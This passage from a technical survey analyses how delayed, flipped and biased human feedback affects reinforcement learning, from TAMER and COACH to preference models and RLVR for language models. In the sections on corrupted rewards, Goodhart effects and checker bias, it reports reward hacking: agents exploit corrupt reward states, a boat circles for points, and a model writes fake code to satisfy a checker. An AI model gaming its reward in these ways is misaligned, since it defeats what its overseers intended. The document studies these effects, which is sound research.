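Eight people trained agents with the gamma density instead, and their agents did worse. Warnell and colleagues noticed that trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The gamma density gives that period less than 1% of the credit, while the uniform density gives it more than half. The groups were small, but the explanation fits the numbers. It also suggests that the best density depends on the game, because if people reacted at once, a four-second window would spread most of each signal over irrelevant steps.

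### A fixed shift and a fading trace

The real-time version of COACH, which uses feedback to adjust the policy directly, has no delay density. It assumes a fixed delay of $d$ steps and adds an eligibility trace, a running record of earlier actions that fades with time. At each step the trace $e$ and the policy's parameters $\theta$ change as follows:

$$e\leftarrow\lambda e+\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a_{t-d}|s_{t-d})}{\pi_\theta(a_{t-d}|s_{t-d})},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f_{t+1}\,e$$

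At each step, the action from $d$ steps ago enters the trace at full weight, and the weights already in the trace are multiplied by $\lambda$. More recent actions are not yet in the trace, so the signal cannot affect them. MacGlashan and colleagues set $d=6$ for their robot, a delay of 0.198 seconds, to match the fastest human responses. For ordinary praise and criticism they set $\lambda=0.95$, which halves an action's weight about every 0.45 seconds. If the supervisor takes 0.8 seconds to react, the action they meant still gets about 40% of full weight.

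A second trace, applied to a special reward of +4, let the trainer credit much earlier actions. With $\lambda=0.9999$, an action from two minutes earlier kept about 70% of its weight. The trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave the +4 to strengthen everything it had done on the way. This also strengthens any mistakes, so the long trace is only useful after a stretch of mostly good behaviour.

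An exponential trace always gives the most weight to the newest action, even if most reactions take longer than the fixed shift. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (2025) addresses the same weakness in models of learning in the brain. Ordinary traces mix everything that happens during a delay, but a trace modelled on a cascade of chemical reactions can give the most weight to a particular moment seconds or minutes earlier. TAMER's gamma density has the form of a two-step cascade, because it is the distribution of the sum of two successive exponential delays averaging 0.28 seconds each.

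### Timing errors follow the agent's habits

Mistimed labels create noise that is correlated with the agent's policy, because they fall on whatever the agent usually does just before or after the behaviour that the person noticed. Random flips, by contrast, are equally likely to affect any label.

Suppose the delivery robot clips a plant in one half-second step and always backs away correctly in the next. The supervisor presses "bad" half a second after the clip ends and "good" half a second after the recovery ends. Both presses are correct and equally prompt. With the gamma density, the recovery receives the "bad" with weight 0.53 and the "good" with weight 0.34. Deep TAMER's weighted average for it is

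$$\frac{-0.53+0.34}{0.53+0.34}\approx-0.22$$

The robot would learn that backing away is slightly bad, even though the supervisor praised it every time. The clip scores about −0.55. With the uniform density, the recovery scores +0.25, but both presses count equally toward the clip, so it scores 0, as if it were harmless.

Repeating the same episode a thousand times gives the same averages. If the robot froze after a clip instead of backing away, the criticism would be assigned to freezing, so the pattern of errors changes as the policy does. Varied episodes help because a recovery that also follows other events will receive more accurate labels there, and because the differences between episodes can be used, through TAMER's combined error, to identify which step the criticism belongs to. If the same two steps always occur together at the same interval, the data may not be enough to separate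 them.

Small timing errors matter less when decisions are very fast. A robot that acts every 33 milliseconds usually repeats the same action in nearly the same state, so feedback applied three steps away from the intended action is still roughly correct. Timing errors do most of their harm where behaviour changes, such as at a turn at a junction, and the supervisor often cares about those decisions.

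### An observer who is late, misses things and leaves

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) simulated an observer with several human weaknesses. The observer watched an agent in an 8-by-8 maze and sent +1 if a move brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. The label arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The observer also missed some moves, at a rate the researchers varied, and in some experiments it stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes. A second task used a taxi that had to collect a passenger before driving to a destination.

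They compared four learners. A deep Q-network, or DQN, used a neural network to learn action values from the task reward alone. A second DQN added the observer's labels to that reward as they arrived. Deep TAMER learned only from the labels. The new method, DQN-TAMER, trained one network $\hat Q$ on the task reward and another, $\hat H$, on the labels, and combined them only to choose an action:

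$$a=\arg\max_a\big[\alpha_q\hat Q(s,a)+\alpha_h\hat H(s,a)\big]$$

Both weights started at 1. The human weight $\alpha_h$ shrank by a factor of 0.9999 at every step, so it halved about every 6,900 steps. Observer errors could mislead the agent early in training, but they never entered $\hat Q$, and their influence on the agent's choices faded. If labels are instead part of the reward, a misplaced label changes the value of one action, and the learning rule passes that change back to earlier states.

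Adding the labels to the reward made the DQN learn better than it did alone, but when the labels were delayed, its performance fell to about the level of the plain DQN. This is unsurprising, because a learner that treats every label as immediate applies 70% of them to the wrong move. In this comparison, ignoring the delay mainly made the feedback useless, though Arakawa and colleagues warn that it can also make feedback harmful.

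DQN-TAMER assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. This assumption deliberately differed from the true distribution, since a designer would not know the real one. DQN-TAMER still learned faster and reached better results than the other three methods. Less frequent feedback hurt every method that used it, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. When the observer left, Deep TAMER stopped improving because it had no other source of information, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the task reward.

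The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of allowing for delay from that of keeping two networks. A DQN that spread each label over the last three moves before adding it to the reward would have been a useful comparison. The experiment also tested robustness to a wrong delay distribution only in a mild case, since the assumed window contained every delay that could occur. In Bowling, by contrast, the gamma density left almost no credit for the delays that mattered.

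Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car to navigate a physical maze using a person's facial expressions as feedback. A camera and a neural network converted a happy face into +1 and angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad faces into −1. The network misread about 15% of expressions, which reversed the sign of the feedback, but the car still learned the route. The demonstration had no comparison run with correctly read faces, so it doesn't show how much the errors slowed learning.

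### From delay densities to constant shifts

Later work changed the form of the feedback to simplify its timing. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked people to hover a mouse over a scale while they watched, which gave a rating for every step. The researchers argued that with a continuous stream of ratings, it is reasonable to assume a constant delay and shift the whole stream back. They used a delay of 2 seconds for a version of Bowling and 1 second for two maze games, in which the agent had to find a treasure or catch another player. They chose these values through trials on themselves.

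Fifty people with no prior training then used the same shifts. In the maze games, their agents' success rates were up to 40 percentage points higher than those of a version of Deep TAMER adapted for continuous actions. GUIDE also learned from the task reward, which the adapted Deep TAMER did not, so the constant shift cannot explain the whole difference. One shift may not suit everybody, since people with faster reflexes tended to train better agents in the chasing game. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is probably because their ratings matched the right actions more closely.

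In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the ratings from those 50 people to compare short clips within five-second windows of ten clips each, treating differences under 5% of the rating range as ties. They did this because a person's standards can change during training but should stay fairly steady for five seconds. With ratings from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, this method beat GUIDE in all three games once the human had left. With ratings from all 50, it fell slightly behind GUIDE in the treasure game until Ji and Chen combined the judgements of models trained on different people. Comparing ratings doesn't correct their timing, so if each rating refers to an earlier clip, the comparison ranks the wrong clips.

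Some researchers still use fixed windows. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, had a person judge replays of recorded navigation attempts and applied each signal to the preceding 600 milliseconds.

Feedback can come before the behaviour it refers to. Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, recorded one person playing three Atari games while saying only "yes" and "no". The player said some words in reaction to what had just happened and others in anticipation of what was about to happen. The researchers therefore matched each word with the play from half a second before it started to half a second after it ended. The delay densities and shifts described above give no credit to actions that come after the feedback. This player controlled the game and knew what was coming, but a supervisor who sees a robot heading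 for a plant might also press "bad" early.

An agent can learn a delay distribution if it eventually finds out what each delay was. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, handle network delays that are unknown when the agent acts but become known once its command arrives. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how long an action's effects take to appear in the environment. But when a supervisor presses a button, the agent isn't told how late the press was. Ji and Chen suggest a warm-up phase to fit the window and the tie threshold to each person. A similar phase could measure the delay by having the robot make a few obvious mistakes at known times and recording how long the supervisor takes to respond.

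## When does noise change the policy that is learned?

A reinforcement learning agent maximises expected reward, so errors that average to zero for every action leave the best policy as it was. Let the observed reward be $\tilde r=r+n$, where $n$ is the error. If the mean of $n$ is zero whatever the agent does, then for every policy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\tilde r_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

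The errors only slow learning down. In the delivery example, the lobby route is worth 0.9 and the corridor 0.729, a difference of 0.171. If errors give the measured return of each trip a standard deviation of 1, the robot needs about 270 trips along each route before the difference is twice its standard error. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it needs about 70.

### Equal error rates shrink the signal

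Suppose $y=+1$ for behaviour that deserves "good" and $y=-1$ for behaviour that deserves "bad", and the supervisor presses the wrong button with probability $\varepsilon$. The mean label is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,y-\varepsilon\,y=(1-2\varepsilon)\,y$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, good behaviour earns 0.8 on average and bad behaviour earns −0.8. The random error in an average of $N$ labels shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so an agent needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to make up for the weaker signal. That is 1.6 times as many at $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 6 times at 0.3 and 100 times at 0.45. This estimate assumes that the returns vary by about the same amount with and without the errors. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the agent learns the opposite of what the supervisor wants.

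Multiplying all the labels by 0.8 doesn't change which policy is best when the labels are the only reward, but it can when they are added to a task reward. Suppose the supervisor dislikes the first move through the lobby and each "bad" subtracts 0.2 from the reward. The lobby route is then worth 0.7, less than the corridor's 0.729. If the supervisor presses "good" by mistake 10% of the time, adding 0.2, the average penalty falls to 0.16. That raises the lobby route's value to 0.74, so the robot maximizes its reward by taking it. A designer who knows the flip rate can fix this by dividing the labels by 0.8.

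Making the labels larger also makes their errors larger. Yu and colleagues tried labels of magnitude 100 in pole-balancing, where the task's own reward is only 1 per step. At a flip rate of 10%, those labels have a standard deviation of 60.

### Unequal error rates pay for extra steps

People may be more reluctant to criticise than to praise. Let $e_+$ be the probability that good behaviour gets a "bad", and $e_-$ the probability that bad behaviour gets a "good". Good behaviour then earns $1-2e_+$ on average, and bad behaviour earns $2e_--1$. A single formula covers both:

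$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid y]=(e_--e_+)+(1-e_+-e_-)\,y$$

The first term is a constant that the agent receives at every step, whatever it does. The second is the shrunken signal. With $e_+=0.1$ and $e_-=0.3$, the mean label is $0.2+0.6y$, which is 0.8 for good behaviour and −0.4 for bad behaviour.

If every attempt lasts the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to every policy and does no harm. The constant matters when the agent can choose how long an attempt lasts. Suppose the supervisor means to praise each step towards the office and criticise each step back. With correct labels and $\gamma=0.9$, delivering through the lobby earns 1.9 and pacing back and forth forever earns about 0.53. With the lenient supervisor's labels, delivery earns 1.52 and pacing earns about 2.32. The errors have created a positive circuit, whereas with correct labels the rewards for a lap would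 sum to zero before discounting.

A harsh supervisor has the opposite effect. With $e_+=0.3$ and $e_-=0.1$, good steps earn 0.4 on average and bad steps earn −0.8. Without discounting, a route with three good steps and two unavoidable bad ones should earn 1, but it earns −0.4 on average. If the robot can end the attempt immediately with a reward of 0, it earns more by doing so than by completing the route.

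With two possible labels, noise preserves the order of individual actions as long as $e_++e_-$ is below 1. With three or more levels, noise can change that order. Suppose a supervisor rates moves from 1 to 3 but gives a move that deserves a 3 a rating of 1 60% of the time. That move then averages 1.8, less than a correctly rated 2. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) models this kind of error for continuous rewards. It divides the range of rewards into intervals and gives each interval its own probabilities of turning into another. These errors can make a different policy optimal.

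### The surrogate reward

If the designer knows both error rates, they can undo the bias by subtracting the constant and dividing by the shrinkage. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, call the result a surrogate reward. For labels of +1 and −1 it is

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-(e_--e_+)}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

With $e_+=0.1$ and $e_-=0.3$, an observed +1 becomes $0.8/0.6\approx1.33$ and an observed −1 becomes $-1.2/0.6=-2$. "Bad" counts for more because this supervisor rarely uses it by mistake. The averages come out right:

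$$\text{good: }0.9\times1.33-0.1\times2=1,\qquad\text{bad: }0.3\times1.33-0.7\times2=-1$$

For more than two reward levels, Wang and colleagues put the error probabilities in a confusion matrix, $C$, whose entry $c_{jk}$ is the probability that level $j$ appears as level $k$. Multiplying the list of true reward levels by the inverse of $C$ gives the surrogate values. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning action values, still converges to the optimal values with these surrogate rewards.

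The correction makes rewards more variable. Correct labels for a good action would all be 1, but its surrogate rewards are either 1.33 or −2. Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$, or 2.8 in this example. As the sum of the two error rates approaches 1, the correction divides by a number close to zero and the variance grows without limit.

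Designers rarely know the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimated them by taking the most common observed reward for each state and action as the true one, then counting how often the others appeared. This requires many observations of the same situation and a true reward that doesn't vary. It also assumes the most common reward is correct, so a supervisor who praises most bad moves would look accurate.

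In their 2018 experiments, one task was balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. The true reward was always +1, and the noise turned some of these rewards into −1. At a high noise level, a deep Q-network lasted an average of 17.2 steps with the noisy rewards and 185.8 with the surrogate rewards, or 189.3 when it estimated the error rates. The low score makes sense because once more than half the rewards become −1, the average reward per step is negative, so the best policy is to drop the pole.

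The results on Atari games were more mixed. With estimated error rates, the surrogate rewards raised scores by an average of 84.6% across five games at 10% noise and 80.8% at 30%. At 30% noise, however, the Seaquest score fell from 408.7 to 262.4 and the Phoenix score hardly changed. Wang and colleagues trained only three policies for each game and setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also injected all the errors themselves using a fixed matrix, which is the kind of noise the correction was designed to handle.

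### Errors that depend on where the agent is

A fixed pair of error rates cannot describe a supervisor whose camera has a blind spot. Suppose the far end of the corridor is out of view, and the supervisor assumes all is well and presses "good" whenever the robot is there. The overall error rate may be tiny early in training, because the robot rarely goes there. But the robot can learn to stay there, and the error rate rises as it does.

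Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this problem a formal model. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ determines what the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

A hypothetical household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, so it observes the maximum reward. In 2016, Amodei and Clark described a real agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

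Without further assumptions, no agent can solve this problem. Everitt and colleagues measured performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. They proved that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a second one in which every true reward $\dot R(s)$ becomes $1-\dot R(s)$ and a different corruption produces identical observations, so the agent acts the same way in both. At each step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so a higher reward in one means an equally lower reward in the other.

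Simplifying assumptions about the corruption and the environment do not help much. Everitt and colleagues let the agent know that some states are safe from corruption and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. They also assumed an environment with no traps and plenty of rewarding states. An ordinary reward maximiser could still lose almost all the available true reward, and so could a Bayesian agent that used observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Advise avoids this failure because it assumes a known error rate that is the same everywhere, whereas these agents cannot tell which of the other states are corrupt.

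An agent can learn more reliably if it receives feedback about a state while it is in a different one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. If it can also ask a person in the kitchen, the short circuit doesn't affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a safe state, or from more than $2q$ states, which guarantees that most of the observations are correct. For the delivery robot, this could mean that a supervisor reviews footage from a second camera at the depot. This wouldn't help if the supervisor wrongly believed that the corridor was always empty, because they would give the same wrong answer from anywhere. Everitt and colleagues note that such human misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

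The agent can also quantilise instead of fully maximising observed reward. It then chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays in the state it chose. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably choose a good one. In the easy environments, with at most 0.1% of states corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06 per step, where the maximum possible is 1.

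Everitt and colleagues tried this in a small grid with one corrupt tile, whose observed reward was 1 and true reward was 0, and up to four goal tiles truly worth 0.9. With four goal tiles, Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile, averaging an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 had almost the same observed reward, 0.915, but a true reward of 0.765. Its results varied widely between runs because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile. With only one goal tile, its true reward was 0.049, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised it to 0.378.

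Wrong labels do the most damage when an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an agent that receives one comparison per attempt while an adversary can flip up to $F$ of them over $K$ attempts. The leading part of the paper's bound on total regret has one term that grows as $\sqrt K$, from ordinary uncertainty, and another that grows in proportion to $F$. If the adversary can flip a fixed share of the labels, the bound on the average loss per attempt never reaches zero, however long training lasts. The bound is larger for a cautious agent. If the agent maximises its average return over the worst 10% of attempts rather than over all attempts, the ordinary term is about 3.2 times as large, and the adversary's term is 10 times as large because a few flips can be concentrated on those bad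 attempts. These are upper limits, so the actual losses may be smaller.

### Choosing the highest score selects for error

Even zero-mean errors that are unrelated to quality can mislead an agent if the same behavior always gets the same error. When a supervisor's finger slips at random, the robot can repeat the move and the slips average out. Repetition doesn't help with a reward model that gives the same answer the same score each time, and a policy trained to maximize that score will learn to produce the answers that the model overrates.

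Let the measured reward be $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, an option with a measured reward of 4 has a true value of 2 on average. If the error's variance is 9 instead, the average true value is only 0.4. In both cases, choosing an option with a higher measured reward still improves the true value on average, but by less than the increase in measured reward.

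Whether this improvement continues depends on how often extreme errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, which become rare at least exponentially fast as they get larger, from heavy-tailed ones, which become rare more slowly than any exponential. They considered an agent that accepts only options with $U$ above a threshold $t$. If $X$ has a sufficiently heavy tail, much heavier than that of $V$, and the two are independent, then

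$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid U\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit, the selected options are no better than randomly picked ones, because a very high score almost always comes from a very large error. If the error's tail is light enough and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options instead grows without bound.

Developers of language models try to contain such errors with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the original one. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose a policy behaves normally except that, with a small probability $c/t$, it produces something with a score above $t$. This raises the average score by about $c$, at a cost in KL divergence of roughly

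$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

If the original policy's score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, then $c=10$ and $t=10{,}000$ raise the average score by 10 with a divergence of only 0.02, and larger values of $t$ reduce the divergence further. With an exponential tail, where $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$, the logarithm grows as fast as $t$ and the divergence stays near $c$. So under heavy tails, some policies have arbitrarily high scores, almost no divergence and no more true value than the original. The proof doesn't show that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would grow together.

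They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors, although one test was ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that a policy could exploit with only a small divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a divergence of 13.35.

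Praise and criticism of fixed size cannot have heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. But it does not protect against a corrupt state. All the rewards in Everitt and colleagues' grid lay between 0 and 1, and Q-learning still ended up on the worst tile. The theorems showing good results for light-tailed errors also assume that the error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice.

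### Language models trained on flipped and random rewards

Much of the recent evidence on noisy rewards comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer with a reference or runs its code on tests, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction removes the constant that unequal error rates add, which leaves a signal proportional to $J=1-e_+-e_-$, the same factor as in the surrogate reward.

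Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what follows for the probability $p$ that the model answers a question wrongly. With learning rate $\eta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ in the observed rewards, it changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

If $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise affects only how long that takes. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python code showed the same boundary. But the equation describes training without a time limit. At $J=0.3$, Rad and colleagues' models scored 16.0 when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 when most accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without noise, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a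 survey of 58 studies. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared several noise structures and model families within limited training budgets, and its results were consistent with noise mainly affecting the speed of learning.

A model can learn well even when many of its rewards are flipped. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although $J=0.4$ predicts only slower learning.

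Training may be less tolerant of wrong labels that resemble the model's own mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some earlier "noisy" training data contained many correct labels, which made training look more robust than it was. When the wrong labels came from the model's own errors, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points at 10% noise and by 9.8 points when every label was wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's most frequent wrong answer as the incorrect label. Most models came close to their normal performance with up to 30% of labels wrong. Qwen tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, but on graph problems both Qwen and Llama got worse at 50%.

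Some models improve even when the rewards are random. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from random rewards. Random rewards have $J=0$, so the improvement cannot have come from information about which answers were right.

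Researchers still disagree about where the gain comes from. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of an output. With random rewards, increases and decreases in probability would otherwise cancel on average, but clipping makes them uneven, which can strengthen habits the model already has, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's choices are.

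Memorisation is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found a gain for Qwen and none for Llama. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama, which suggests that the test problems were in Qwen's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a marginal gain on LiveMathBench, which did not show this contamination. The same LiveMathBench questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, perhaps because the model had learned the expected answer format.

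*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed. This rules out luck in which answers were rewarded as the cause of the difference, so at least part of the effect must come from the model being trained.

These findings are weak evidence that human errors are harmless. A pretrained model already produces some correct answers, and training only has to make them more common, but a robot that starts from nothing has no correct behavior to strengthen. Comparing answers to the same question also cancels a constant bias, but the delivery robot lacks this protection when its supervisor's presses serve directly as reward. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. The random-reward result does suggest that anyone who trains on human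 ratings could use a second training run with shuffled ratings as a control, to see how much of the improvement remains.

Checkers that consistently reward the wrong thing are a closer parallel to human bias. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. One model solved 85.6% of problems when trained with correct checking. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3% because nearly every answer now earned the reward, which left little to learn from. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

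Rewarding "python" also rewarded bad reasoning because answers with that word tended to be wrong, whereas answers that began with "Certainly" could still contain sound arithmetic. Random flips at rates of 20% and 50% mostly just delayed learning in the same task. Consistently rejecting correct answers also did little harm, since the models could avoid whatever triggered the rejection. For example, when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

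The error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the true value, whether above or below it. Accepting them on only one side halved the range of accepted errors but made final performance worse, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates. A rater who is impressed by confident openings, or who forgives mistakes in only one direction, could cause the same problem even if they make few mistakes on the model's answers before training.

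## How do raters' errors pass into a reward model learned from comparisons?

An agent that learns from comparisons gets its rewards from a model trained on raters' answers. This reward model scores everything the agent does, including behaviour that no rater has seen. Correct answers about similar behaviour can offset a single mistake, but one that isn't offset can distort the reward in many situations at once.

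### From two clips to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the version of this method that most later work on games and robots builds on. Software cuts recordings of the agent's behaviour into clips one or two seconds long. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or marks them as impossible to compare, in which case the software drops the pair. A neural network assigns a reward to each step of a clip and is trained so that preferred clips tend to have higher total rewards. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward, which produces new clips to compare.

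Training the network requires a formula that converts rewards into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If the rewards in the two clips add up to $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$P(1\succ2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A gap of 0 gives a probability of one half, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. Let $\mu$ be 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and ½ for a tie. Training then minimises the loss

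$$\mathcal L=-\sum\big[\mu\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)+(1-\mu)\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)\big]$$

If the network's predicted rewards add up to 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the loss is 0.13 when the person picks the first clip and 2.13 when they pick the second. Answers with a low predicted probability therefore change the network most.

Only the difference between the two clips' total rewards matters. If the clips have the same length, adding 0.5 to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so comparisons cannot show whether an ordinary step should earn slightly more or slightly less than zero. The sign matters a lot when an agent can end its task early or delay its end, as with the positive circuits in learning from praise. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero. They also removed every ending that depended on the agent's behaviour, but for a different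 stated reason, that endings leak information about the task.

### Slow answers do little harm, but old ones can

Recording the behaviour removes most of the timing problem of live praise and criticism. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took an average of three to five seconds per comparison, longer than the delays that TAMER and COACH have to allow for. The software stored each answer with the clips it concerned, so the delay did not obscure which behaviour the answer referred to. The network still has to infer which moment in a clip led to the preference, but the possible moments all fall within a second or two.

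Answers can still go out of date, because the agent keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, some of the agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The network had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. Contractors who work at an uneven pace can cause a milder version of the problem, because their answers are concentrated on one narrow stage of the agent's behaviour.

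An agent that reuses past experience can also learn from outdated rewards that the current reward model would no longer give. PEBBLE, a later method that *B-Pref* describes, reuses past experience but avoids this problem by recalculating the rewards every time the reward model changes.

### Flips shrink large gaps most

Suppose a rater's considered choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the rater reports the wrong clip with probability $\varepsilon$. If $p$ is the probability of preferring the first clip, the probability of reporting it becomes, in the form that *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses,

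$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With enough answers about a pair, the gap the network learns approaches $\ln\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}$, the value that reproduces this probability. The table shows the result for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| True gap | Better clip chosen, no flips | Better clip chosen, 10% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.42 |
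| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.05 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 90% | 2.19 |

When raters choose the worse clip a tenth of the time, however much better the other clip is, their errors limit the reward gap that the model can learn. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90–10 split corresponds to a gap of $\ln 9\approx2.20$, so no pair fitted on its own can have a larger gap. Under this model, a split vote always means that the clips have similar rewards, even when some raters simply chose the wrong clip by accident.

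The fitted gaps also no longer add up. Suppose clip A is truly 2 better than B, and B is 2 better than C, so A is 4 better than C. Fitted separately, these gaps are 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. But the network gives each clip a single total, so the gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two. With equal numbers of answers about each pair, the best fit is 1.21, 1.21 and 2.43. A different mix of pairs would give different gaps, so the designer's choice of which pairs to ask about now affects the reward even with unlimited data.

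Flipped comparisons shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones, which can change which policy the learned reward ranks first. Suppose a delivery robot's careful policy waits for people in the lobby, so its lobby clip is worth 4 more than the hasty policy's. The hasty policy's clips are worth 1.5 more at each of two later doorways. Raters compare only clips from the same place. Ignoring discounting, the careful policy is better by 4 − 3 = 1. But the gaps fitted to the raters' comparisons are 2.05 for the lobby and 1.12 for each doorway, so the hasty policy comes out ahead by 0.19 and the robot learns to be hasty. When raters give praise and criticism instead, flips at this rate shrink every average by the same factor, 0.8. With comparisons, the factor is close to 0.8 only for small gaps.

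Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time:

$$P(1\succ2)=0.9\,\sigma(r_1-r_2)+0.05$$

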